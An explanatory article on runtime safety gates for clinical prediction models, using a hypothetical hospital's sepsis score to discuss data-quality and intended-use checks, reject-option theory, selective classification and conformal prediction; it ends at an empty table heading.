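# Runtime safety gating of clinical prediction models: when output may run, must pause or should be withheld

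## What a runtime gate is and what it decides

A clinical prediction model is software that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk that they have a certain condition now or will have a certain event later. Hospitals use these models to catch infections early, identify ward patients who are getting worse, predict who will be readmitted and triage patients arriving at the emergency department. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include everything from logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, to deep neural networks, but not simple rule-based alerts.

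A model in live use produces a number every time it runs, even if blood results it needs are missing or the patient is very different from the people whose records the developers used. A runtime gate is the set of checks and rules that determines, at each run, whether the clinician sees that number unchanged, sees it with a warning, or does not see it. The hospital may also stop the model for all patients until people have reviewed it.

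### From the hospital record to the alert

Sepsis is a good running example because hospitals widely use prediction models for it and a delay of hours matters. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Sepsis* (2024), describes it as an extreme immune response to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill, and says treatment works best when it starts early. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* repeats the formal definition from a 2016 international consensus, "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Common signs include fever, a fast heart rate and confusion, which many other illnesses also cause.

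A hypothetical hospital calculates a sepsis score every 15 minutes for each adult in its emergency department and on its wards. The details are based on a real product, version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the electronic-record company Epic Systems. By the company's own count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

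The score reaches a clinician in five steps. Data feeds carry laboratory results, vital signs and nurses' entries into the record. A program calculates features from them, such as the latest white cell count or the change in heart rate since the morning. The Epic model uses 66 features, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model computes a score between 0 and 100 from these features. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The hospital compares the score with a threshold it chooses (Epic suggests 25 for a first evaluation). A score at or above the threshold sets off an alert, which may be a pop-up that the doctor must click away, a line on a dashboard or worklist, or a page to a nurse.

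These steps take time, and any of them can fail. *From compute to care* reports on CHARTwatch, an early-warning system in live hospital use. One pass through its pipeline took a little over three minutes on average, and the system was down for 52.5 of 14,016 hours, 32.5 of them unplanned. That is a respectable uptime of 99.6%, but somebody still has to decide beforehand what the wards will do when the system is down.

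### Four situations on one ward

If the laboratory feed fails, the program fills in missing blood results with old or typical values and still produces a new score every 15 minutes. A patient whose blood results are worsening could therefore keep a reassuring score of 12. A check on the age of the inputs would catch this. The gate could then **withhold** the score, so that the clinician sees none for this patient at that moment, while the model keeps running for patients with recent results. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, goes further and recommends suspending a system whenever required inputs are unavailable.

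Epic, for example, recommends disregarding scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no blood count is available yet, because those scores varied so much in internal testing. Wong and colleagues followed this advice when they tested the model at four US health systems, so they had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A live gate with the same rule would be easy to defend on grounds of accuracy, but it would have left these patients without any score before onset.

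Next, a three-year-old arrives, and a configuration error has switched the model on for every bed. The developers built the model using only adults' records. Healthy small children have faster heartbeats than adults, and WHO lists some signs of sepsis in children, such as convulsions, that are not on its general list. The child's data are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to build the model, and the child falls outside the model's intended use. The model's calculation does not reveal either problem. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that machine-learning systems can be poor at recognising such a change and go on making confident errors. Here the gate can withhold the score by checking only the date of birth.

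The third patient is a man of 63 whose score goes from 24 to 26 and back to 24. He is an adult, his data are complete, and nothing is broken. A score this near the threshold means the decision is close, but the model may be right that his risk is middling. A reasonable gate might **show the score with a warning** that small changes would move it across the threshold. For cases where the model has little basis for its prediction, *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a safety framework for radiology, proposes that models report their estimated uncertainty with each result so that staff can review the doubtful ones. For most patients on most nights, no check fails and the gate will **show** the score without a warning.

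To **pause** a model is to stop its output for a whole unit or hospital until people have reviewed it. A pause may be needed if, for example, alerts double in a month even though each score passes every check. The cause may be more sepsis or a software update that changed how the record stores a laboratory value, and checking one patient can't show which. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, use the term dataset shift for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives. The causes they list include a more sensitive blood test, a new system of diagnostic codes, a merger that brings in rural patients and a change in what insurers pay for. One remedy they list is to deactivate the model temporarily, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis model in April 2020. *High Time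 for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and, if the change warrants it, revalidating the model before it returns to use.

A patient-level gate examines a single prediction, so it handles the laboratory failure, the child and the borderline score. The doubled alerts need a model-level gate, which examines the model's recent behaviour as a whole. Cardoso and colleagues similarly distinguish failures in one subject from effects visible only across a population. A hospital with only a patient-level gate could pass thousands of scores that each look unremarkable, even though the model had gone badly wrong.

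### Modes, fallbacks and a broken gate

A hospital can run the same check in different modes. In blocking mode, a failed check keeps the output from the clinician. In advisory mode, the clinician still sees the output, but with a warning. In silent mode, the model or the gate runs and the hospital records the results, but clinicians don't see them. Tuttle and colleagues studied the Epic model while three hospitals around Boston were running it silently. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* includes a silent trial as a stage before clinical use, and the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is. A hospital can test a gate the same way, by logging every block it would have made and later checking which ones would have been mistakes.

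Advisory mode relies on people reading warnings, so it can be less cautious than it looks. Amusa and colleagues report that two Duke University hospitals attached alerts to an early-warning score for deteriorating patients. The system produced 175,357 alerts in a year, and nurses ignored 86% of them.

In hospitals, "blocking" can also refer to alerts that stop a clinician's order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* defines a hard stop as an alert that prevents an order from going through, or lets it through only after a significant step such as a call to a pharmacist, and a soft stop as one that usually needs just an acknowledgement. A gate in blocking mode, by contrast, blocks the model and leaves the clinician free to order anything. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, points to a near hard stop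 that caused clinically important delays in treatment. This finding does not apply directly to gates, because the delay arose when clinicians could not act on their own judgement. The corresponding danger with a gate is that a clinician who needed a prompt never gets one.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI in clinical workflows, calls for validating outputs more strictly when patients are very ill, because high-acuity care tolerates fewer missed cases. For less ill patients, it prefers automatic revision to blocking. But withholding an alert can also cause a missed case, so that reasoning justifies stricter blocking for the sickest patients only if something else will catch those cases. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which concerns antibiotic prescribing, treats giving no recommendation as a correct and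 intended output when the conditions for one are not met, so the system does not have to produce an answer for every patient.

The fallback is whatever care relies on when the model's output is absent, such as a simpler score or a nurse's unaided judgement. A fallback can be worse than the model it replaces. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a triage system for Kinyarwanda speakers that, in an early build, switched to a keyword matcher whenever no model was configured. In the developers' test, the matcher caught a small minority of critical cases and sent most of the others to the routine queue with a confident message. The paper doesn't give the exact rates because nobody had saved the script that produced them. The developers removed the matcher. Now, if the model is missing or times out, staff get an error and an instruction to triage by hand, and the system writes nothing to the queue.

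*KinyaMed* calls this failing closed. Here the term applies only to a gate that withholds the output when the gate itself breaks, as any software can. A fail-open gate lets the output through in that case, as though no check existed. Neither setting is safe in general. If the age check in the invented hospital stops working, no adult gets a sepsis score from a fail-closed gate until someone repairs it, while a fail-open gate lets the three-year-old get one.

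### Measuring accuracy

Judging whether a gate helps requires knowing how often the model is right without it. The counts below cover 31,951 hospital stays in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, with an alert at a score of 25 or more. The study reports the sepsis column and the totals. The "no sepsis" cells are calculated from the reported specificity, so they are approximate.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
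|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 650 of 1,049 (62%). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 27,070 of 30,902 (87.6%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 650 of 4,482 (14.5%). Although the model has decent sensitivity and specificity, it produces about six false alerts for every true one because only 3.3% of the stays involved sepsis.

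The area under the curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The model's AUC was 0.86 when calculated by hospital stay. But for patients with sepsis, that calculation uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and ward staff don't know when those eight hours have begun. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. A patient-level gate works on single predictions, so the hourly figures are the relevant ones.

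A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual risks, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a risk of 20% have the condition. AUC can't detect poor calibration because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would miss many more patients. Even when a score isn't a probability, the same number can mean different things in different places. In the validation by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, although each had tuned its copy of the model to local patients.

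### Why approval is not enough, and how a gate can do harm

Before launch, a regulator or hospital committee reviews how a model performed on past patients, but this review is sometimes limited. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* recounts that the first version of the Epic sepsis model ran in hundreds of US hospitals before research on admitted patients found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at standard thresholds. Cardoso and colleagues observe that the studies behind regulatory clearance are often small and use curated data.

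Better studies would fix that, but not the problems with live laboratory data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* adds that a model's performance may change merely on moving from stored records to live use, because the mapping of inputs and the timing of data change. For example, a stored record contains the whole night's blood results, while the live model has only those that the laboratory has released. Approval can establish that a model works for adults with complete data, but whether a particular patient is an adult with complete data has to be checked when the model is used.

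A gate can withhold an output that would have helped (a false block) or let through one that it should have withheld (a missed block). The harm from a missed block depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Finlayson and colleagues cite radiologists who came to rely so heavily on a computer aid for reading mammograms that they detected less disease.

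False blocks are harder to see. Suppose a gate withholds a random 10% of the outputs in the table, so that coverage (the share of cases in which the clinician sees the output) is 90%. The gate removes about 383 false alerts, but 65 patients with sepsis also lose their warning, and the positive predictive value does not change. A gate is worth using only if it identifies bad predictions better than chance, and by enough to outweigh the loss of the good ones it also withholds. Cardoso and colleagues propose withholding failed outputs from users and sending them to an expert, but acknowledge that this can delay care and add to the workload.

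If a withheld score looks the same on screen as a low one, the gate presents a patient whose risk is unknown as safe. *KinyaMed* makes the related point that "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged".

Many hospitals in effect already use a crude runtime gate, muting further alerts for the same patient for some hours after one alert. Wong and colleagues recommend this kind of muting to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which were common in patients who later developed sepsis and suppressed the alerts nearer to onset. The simulation may overstate the harm, since a nurse who has answered the early alarm may watch that patient more closely anyway, but stored scores don't record whether this happens.

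Evidence on gates therefore has to come from several kinds of work. Theory can establish the assumptions under which withholding a prediction is better than showing it. Device documents and specifications describe the checks a manufacturer has built or promised, but seldom how well they work. Researchers can use stored records to count the errors a gate would have caught and the good predictions it would have withheld, but they need experiments to see how clinicians react. Observational studies in working hospitals show what happened to real patients, though usually without separating the causes. After a San Diego hospital introduced a sepsis model called COMPOSER, deaths among its sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. Amusa and colleagues caution that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of other changes in those months. Governance documents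 and surveys provide evidence on who has the authority to pause a model and whether those people know they have it.

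## Theory: when withholding a prediction is better than showing it

A gate needs an estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong to do better than withholding outputs at random. Whoever sets the gate also has to decide how the harm of a wrong output compares with the harm of a missing one. Engineers worked out the basic rule for when to withhold an output in the 1950s, for machines that read characters.

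### Chow's reject option

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem and assigned a loss to each type of error, to rejection (the machine gives no answer) and to correct recognition. Highleyman (1962) credits Chow with the general solution for any table of such losses. In the simplest case, which Chow took up again in 1970, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and d for a rejection. Suppose the most likely class has a probability of 0.7. Answering has an average loss of 0.3, because the answer will be wrong 30% of the time, while rejecting has a loss of d. The average loss is therefore lowest if the machine rejects whenever the highest class probability is below 1 − d.

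*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers two classes with a rejection penalty of 0.2. For sepsis, the system would output "sepsis" if the probability is above 0.8 and "no sepsis" if it is below 0.2, and would withhold a prediction in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the estimates need to be accurate only near the two boundaries. If the rejection penalty is 0.5 or more, rejecting never helps, because even a guess between two equally likely classes is right half the time.

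Withholding a prediction can harm some patients more than others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. A missing sepsis score may matter little in an intensive care unit, where a nurse watches the patient all night, but much more on a ward where one nurse looks after a dozen patients.

Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, where two classes are plausible. It offers no protection when a patient is unlike anyone in the development data. If a model for adults gives a three-year-old a 95% probability of sepsis because of a heart rate that is normal at that age, the rule will allow the alert.

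### Reading a risk–coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a classifier with a reject option as a pair of functions. One makes the prediction. The other, the selection function, equals 1 for cases in which the system gives its output and 0 for those in which it gives none. Coverage is the average value of the selection function, which is the share of cases shown. Selective risk is the average loss among the shown cases:

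selective risk = (average of loss × selection function) ÷ coverage

If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate among the outputs that clinicians see. El-Yaniv and Wiener's theorems assume that the features fully determine the correct label, which is not true of sepsis. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* uses the same two measures without that assumption.

The invented figures below show how to build the curve. A hospital ranks 1,000 past predictions by the model's confidence, starts with the 200 most confident, and adds the rest in batches of 200.

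| Predictions shown | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 2 | 1.0% |
| 400 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% |
| 600 | 60% | 22 | 3.7% |
| 800 | 80% | 50 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |

Each row is a point on the curve and a possible setting for the gate. The bottom row is the model with no gate. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the risk would be about 10% in every row. If confidence ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, the risk would stay at zero up to 90% coverage, then rise to 10% as the 100 errors were included. A real curve lies between those extremes. Going from 80% to 100% coverage adds 200 predictions, of which 50 are wrong, so the error rate among these added predictions is 25%, compared with 10% overall.

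One way to choose a point is to limit selective risk and show as many outputs as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts this with Chow's approach of assigning costs. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv give a method for neural networks in which the user sets the acceptable risk and the classifier rejects enough cases to meet it with high probability. A hospital committee may find it easier to agree on a 4% error rate than on the cost to assign to an error. But a strict limit can leave no outputs to show. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for linear classifiers and some distributions of cases, guaranteeing zero errors requires rejecting every case.

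An ordinary error rate treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a more serious problem for clinical use. In the Boston sepsis data that Tuttle and colleagues analysed, the model was wrong about 13.2% of hospital stays at a threshold of 25, and nearly all of these errors were false alerts. A gate that withheld every alert and kept every low score would mean that no patient ever got a sepsis alert, yet it would look good on the curve because it would cut the selective risk to 1.5% with 86% coverage.

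### A threshold for the clinic

A rule based on benefits and harms avoids this trap. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong. A right output brings benefit b, a wrong one does harm h, and withholding costs c because the fallback is imperfect. Showing the output is worth (1 − p)b − ph on average, and withholding it is worth −c. Withholding is better when

−c > (1 − p)b − ph

which rearranges to

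p > (b + c) / (b + h)

Chow's simple rule is the special case in which b is 0, h is 1 and c is d.

Suppose that a wrong output does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so b = 1 and h = 4. If withholding does no harm, the threshold is 1/5, and the gate should withhold any output with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If withholding an output does 0.5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 1.5/5, or 30%. In the invented data above, the least confident 200 predictions have an error rate of 25%, so the hospital should withhold them in the first case and show them in the second. Showing all 200 does net harm of 50 units (150 right outputs at +1 and 50 wrong ones at −4), while withholding them does no harm in the first case and 100 units in the second.

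All three quantities should be measured from the same baseline. A sensible one is the care that staff would give if the hospital had never had a model. Then b is the improvement over that care, and c covers only the harm that withholding adds relative to it, for example because staff are out of practice or read a missing prediction as a sign of low risk. If b already includes the weakness of unaided judgement, adding that weakness to c counts it twice and makes the gate too lenient.

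Misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, so alerts and low-risk results need separate thresholds. Let q be the probability of sepsis. An alert is wrong with probability 1 − q, and a low-risk result is wrong with probability q. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct alert has a benefit of 9 and a false alarm a harm of 1, while a correct low-risk result has a benefit of 1 and a false one a harm of 19. With c = 0, the formula gives a maximum acceptable probability of error of 9/10 for alerts and 1/20 for low-risk results. The gate should therefore withhold an alert if the probability of sepsis is below 10% and a low-risk result if it is above 5%, so patients between 5% and 10% get no output. Raising c to 0.2 narrows this band to between 6% and 8%. Once c exceeds one third, the band disappears, and the hospital should always show one result or the other.

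In the Boston data, 14.5% of alerts were correct when judged by hospital stay, but only 4% were correct when judged hour by hour. With the same weights, the average alert would be worth showing if the hospital judged it by stay but not if it judged it by hour, so people need to agree on what counts as one prediction before they debate the weights.

Hospitals may be unable to agree on the weights. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that doesn't need them, which maximises the AUC subject to two limits on how often the system may reject. Setting those limits still involves a judgement about how undesirable it is to withhold a prediction, though the judgement is less visible.

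### Conformal prediction

The rules so far assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction instead compares each new patient with past patients whose outcomes are known. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) cites a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer for this method.

The hospital first chooses a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the less a patient resembles others with a given label. One option is the distance between the patient's measurements and those of the most similar patients with that label in the training records. The hospital then assembles a calibration set of patients with known outcomes whose records the developers did not use for training, and computes each patient's score for the correct label.

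When a new patient arrives, the program tries each label in turn. For "sepsis", it computes the new patient's score and counts the septic calibration patients who have a score at least as large. If there are n septic patients in the calibration set, then

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1)

If 11 of 99 septic patients look at least as strange as the new one, the p-value is 12/100, or 0.12. If none do, it is 0.01. The program repeats this for "no sepsis" and discards any label with a p-value at or below a chosen limit, say 0.05. If one label remains, the prediction is clear. If both remain, the data fit either label. If neither remains, the gate rejects the case. It would probably reject the three-year-old, who is far from both septic and non-septic adults. COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, has a gate of this kind.

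Conformal prediction can catch an unfamiliar patient only if the score measures unfamiliarity. A common alternative score is 1 minus the model's probability for the label. With that score, the child whom the model confidently labels septic would conform very well, and the gate would let the alert through.

The main advantage of conformal prediction is that its guarantee needs no assumption about how good the model is. The guarantee does require the new patient and the n calibration patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the correct label gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

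The 5% limit applies on average over patients and possible calibration sets, not necessarily to a particular patient or to women over 80. It also does not limit the share of alerts that are wrong. Suppose a hospital sends an alert whenever the program discards "no sepsis". Among the 30,902 stays without sepsis in the Boston data, the limit would allow about 1,545 false alerts. Even if all 1,049 septic patients also set off an alert, about 60% of alerts would be false.

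*Act or Defer* notes that even when a system's average accuracy is good, its errors can concentrate among the patients it selects for action. It introduces StratCP, a method that limits the expected share of false calls among those patients and returns a set of possible labels for the rest. That share is closer than average accuracy to what a clinician looking at an alert wants to know. Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, apply StratCP with a 5% limit in ophthalmology and neuro-oncology.

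Drift breaks the guarantee because the new patients no longer come from the same source as the calibration set. If a new laboratory analyser gives higher white cell counts, ordinary patients look unusual and the gate rejects far more than 5% of them. Rejecting too few patients is more dangerous. When the laboratory feed fails and the program fills in typical values, patients look more ordinary than they are, so a distance-based gate may reject fewer of them when it should reject more.

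Repeated scoring causes problems even without drift. A patient scored every 15 minutes gets 96 closely related scores in a day, and these are not exchangeable with a calibration set that has one score per stay. The 5% limit also applies to each check separately, so the chance of at least one false rejection during the day can be much higher.

### SCoRE and errors of different sizes

A p-value suits predictions that are either right or wrong, but when predicting length of stay, being off by one day is much less serious than being off by ten. In March 2026 Bai and Jin introduced SCoRE (Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values), which applies to any loss between 0 and 1 and can control either of two risks.

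Marginal deployment risk is the expected loss per patient, counting every withheld output as zero. With a target of 0.05 and 100 patients, the expected total loss from shown outputs is at most 5. A gate could meet this target by showing only five outputs, all of them badly wrong. Selective deployment risk is the expected average loss among only the shown outputs, so the same target would rule this out. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal version when total harm must stay within a fixed limit and the selective version when each shown output should be low-risk. The selective version seems to fit most clinics better, since a doctor reading a score gains nothing from the scores that the gate withheld.

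The e-values in the name are non-negative numbers, one per patient, whose product with the patient's unknown loss averages no more than 1. A large e-value is therefore evidence of a small loss. A second model predicts each patient's loss. For marginal risk, the program adds up the actual losses of all calibration patients whose predicted loss was no higher than the new patient's, adds 1 as the largest possible loss for the new patient, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration patients. It shows the output if the result does not exceed the target. With 999 calibration patients, a sum of 39 and a target of 0.05, the result is 40/1,000, or 0.04, so the clinician sees the prediction.

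The guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, although the gate then withholds far more than necessary. Controlling selective risk is more complicated because the program has to consider a batch of patients together, which would suit a morning worklist. Bai and Jin leave for future work an extension to patients who arrive one after another and need an immediate decision.

Their clinical experiment used 10,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital patients. They trained a model on half of the records to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. They used 3,000 of the remaining records to train the loss predictor, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The loss was the squared error, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over repeated runs, both risks stayed close to the chosen targets, and the gate still released a useful number of predictions.

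This is good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds. But the experiment imposed no shift on the data, and calibration and test patients came from the same pool, so it provides little evidence about a hospital whose patients or laboratory have changed. The model also predicted length of stay, where errors are more often inconvenient than deadly. Finally, the rescaling makes a target for selective risk hard to interpret. If the largest possible error were 60 days, a target of 0.01 would allow a mean squared error of 36, equivalent to being wrong by six days every time.

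Bai and Jin also extend SCoRE to covariate shift, where the mix of patients changes but the relation between their features and outcomes does not. The extended method gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new population. If a merger brings in more elderly patients, this reweighting can restore the guarantee. The restored guarantee is exact if the correct weights are known, and approximate, with enough data, if the hospital has to estimate them. In simulations with estimated weights, the risks stayed under control. But reweighting cannot correct for a change in what a laboratory value means, because the same number then corresponds to a different chance of illness.

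### Assumptions that can fail in a hospital

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* states that they can't be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help if the model is consistently overconfident about sepsis, for example, but they help less if it is overconfident only about patients on dialysis, who are a small part of either class.

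Recalibration, the usual remedy for wrong probabilities, often doesn't change which predictions the gate withholds. If it applies the same increasing function to every predicted risk, the patients stay in the same order, and a gate that withholds the least confident 10% of predictions will usually withhold them for mostly the same patients. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, divides the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one into five sources of error and concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. To improve the ranking, developers need a better measure of uncertainty, which usually requires new information about the patient or the model.

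Thresholds also need a lot of local data. With a limit of 0.05, a label's p-value cannot fall to the limit until the hospital has at least 19 calibration patients with that label. With 99 septic patients, the gate will discard the correct label for 5% of septic patients on average across hospitals, but the true figure at a given hospital could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. With 999, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. At the Boston rate of sepsis, collecting 999 cases takes about 30,000 hospital stays, nearly the whole of the three-hospital dataset. Using patients from elsewhere is risky because the same score can mean different things at different health systems, as Wong and colleagues found. By the time a small hospital has collected enough of its own cases, the oldest ones may be out of date.

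*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model gives guidance in easy cases and leaves difficult ones to a human expert. The theory usually assumes that the expert then decides as if no model existed, and this assumption deserves the most suspicion. A nurse who is used to a new score every 15 minutes may instead take a gap as a sign that nothing is wrong, or may examine the patient more carefully because the gap suggests a problem. The withheld cases are also likely to be harder than average for people, so a clinician's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on these cases.

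In the clinic rule, c accounts for all of this. With b = 1 and h = 4, a nurse who is falsely reassured might raise c to 1, which would move the threshold from 0.20 to 0.40. A nurse who looks harder might make withholding better than never having had a model. If c were then −0.5, the threshold would be 0.10. An experiment with clinicians has tested the assumption.

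## Device documents and specifications: checks on data and intended use

Chow's rule and conformal prediction both take the patient's data as given, so neither corrects a creatinine result that belongs to someone else. Hospitals therefore also need simpler checks, run before or alongside the model, of data quality and of whether the patient falls within the intended use. Most are comparisons that a hospital can write down before it has any outcome data of its own, which is a big practical advantage over the statistical methods. However, wrong data often look plausible and can pass these checks.

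### Checks on the data

The simplest check is whether the required inputs exist. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the decision summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued when it authorised Prenosis's software of that name in April 2024. The software uses up to 22 inputs and needs 12 of them, including blood pressure, temperature, white cell count and creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function). If one of the 12 is missing, the screen shows "Result Pending" and lists the tests that staff still need to order or wait for. After three and a half hours, it changes to "No Result". The software estimates any of the other ten inputs that are missing and lists them on the screen.

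This check has to run on the raw feed, before any program fills the gaps with typical values.

A range check then looks for impossible values. According to Innolitics, the ImmunoScore accepts temperatures from 11 to 45 °C, so it would reject a reading of 98.6 in Fahrenheit. But it accepts creatinine values from 0 to 1,000. A normal creatinine is about 1 in mg/dL, the American unit, and about 88 in µmol/L, which most other countries use. If a laboratory sent 88 without converting it, the value would pass the check and the model would read it as catastrophic kidney failure. Limits this wide catch little besides corrupted data. Narrower limits catch more errors but begin to reject true results from the sickest patients, which can be extreme. Checking the unit label on each result avoids this trade-off, as long as the label is correct.

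Prenosis also simulated input errors by altering each patient's values 1,000 times within the tolerances expected of laboratories and monitors, such as 10% for creatinine and 1 °C for temperature. The scores barely changed. This suggests that they tolerate ordinary measurement noise, but the simulation did not test errors as large as the 88-fold unit error described above.

Each measurement also needs an age limit. The sample screen in FDA's summary combines a blood pressure from 22:47 with a platelet count from 11:48, eleven hours earlier. That may be acceptable for platelets, but a patient's blood pressure could collapse in that time. If the feed records when a result arrived instead of when the nurse drew the blood, an old sample will look new and could pass the limit.

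A separate check should cover the feed as a whole. Suppose the age limit for blood results is 24 hours and the laboratory feed fails at noon. Results from blood taken at 11:00 will keep passing the age check until 11:00 the next day. A rule that raises an alarm when no result has arrived for any patient in the past hour would catch the failure by 13:00. It would not catch a failure that stops only the creatinine results.

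The gate needs a separate rule for duplicate and mismatched records. An unconscious man may get a temporary record on arrival and a second one when his family identifies him, with his blood results split between the two. The gate can withhold the score if two open records share a name and date of birth, or if the patient number on a result differs from the one in the record. If a nurse labels one patient's blood with another's name, all the identifiers will match, and a large change from the named patient's previous result may be the only sign of the error.

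The model may also stop receiving creatinine results if the laboratory gives the test a new code. Comparing the codes in use with an approved list will reveal the change. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a guide to testing sepsis models, warns that changes to the electronic record can cause critical failures that automated controls miss. It recommends giving clinicians a named contact for reporting problems. Clinicians may be the first to detect such a failure, for example by noticing that every score on a ward has been low for several days.

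Checking that a value is present, recent, in the right unit and within range cannot catch an error built into the measurement. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite evidence that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, more often miss low oxygen in Black patients. A reading of 94% would pass all these checks even if the true value were 88%. A blood sample would show the difference, but a hospital cannot take one every 15 minutes.

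### Checks on intended use

The ImmunoScore documents show how an age check can fail, even though it looks like the easiest of these checks. According to FDA's summary, nobody evaluated the product in patients under 18. Yet the software accepts ages from 0 to 110, and age is one of the ten inputs it can estimate. It estimates a missing age from the patient's other values, using patterns in development data that came only from adults, so a child with no recorded age would get an adult one. A hospital should check the recorded date of birth before the model runs and withhold the score if there isn't one, although this won't catch a wrong date.

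The care setting matters because normal values differ between hospital units. The ImmunoScore has not been validated for intensive care or labour wards, and labour itself raises the heart rate and white cell count. A gate can read a patient's location from the record, but it will misclassify someone who needs intensive care and is waiting on an ordinary ward for a bed.

CHAI suggests measuring a sepsis model's accuracy after excluding patients who are already on antibiotics, have had invasive surgery in the past 24 hours or have had a bone marrow transplant, because the usual figures may overestimate how well the model performs in actual use. The same exclusions can be used to gate the model's output at runtime. This gate depends on what staff have recorded, so it may miss a transplant done at another hospital.

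Gating rules are harder to write for patients already on treatment. Once a doctor has started antibiotics for suspected sepsis, an alert gives the team no new information, and a falling score may look like recovery. FDA's summary states that the ImmunoScore is not for monitoring the response to treatment. But a gate that withholds the score for everyone on antibiotics would also withhold it for a patient who is taking tablets for a bladder infection and is now developing sepsis. The rule should therefore specify how the antibiotic is given and why, provided that prescribers record the reason reliably.

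Timing rules depend on what the model is for, so an order for a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) could stop one sepsis model but allow another to run. According to CHAI, alerts are less useful once the search for an infection has begun, so the order is a sensible point at which to stop a model that screens everyone. The ImmunoScore, however, is only for patients who have had a blood culture ordered. Like a laboratory test, it gives a single result, which covers the next 24 hours, and it is not for continuous monitoring.

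The intended use also includes software and equipment versions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received version updates. A gate can compare the version number with the one the hospital tested, and pause the model if they differ. This check won't detect a scanner or camera that has drifted out of adjustment, because drift doesn't change the version number.

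### A complete gate for the sepsis score

The table sets out a gate for the hypothetical hospital that scores each adult every 15 minutes. The limits are illustrative. Before using them, a hospital should test them on its old records to see how many scores each limit would have withheld.

| Check | Limit | If it fails | Message to the clinician | Also notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
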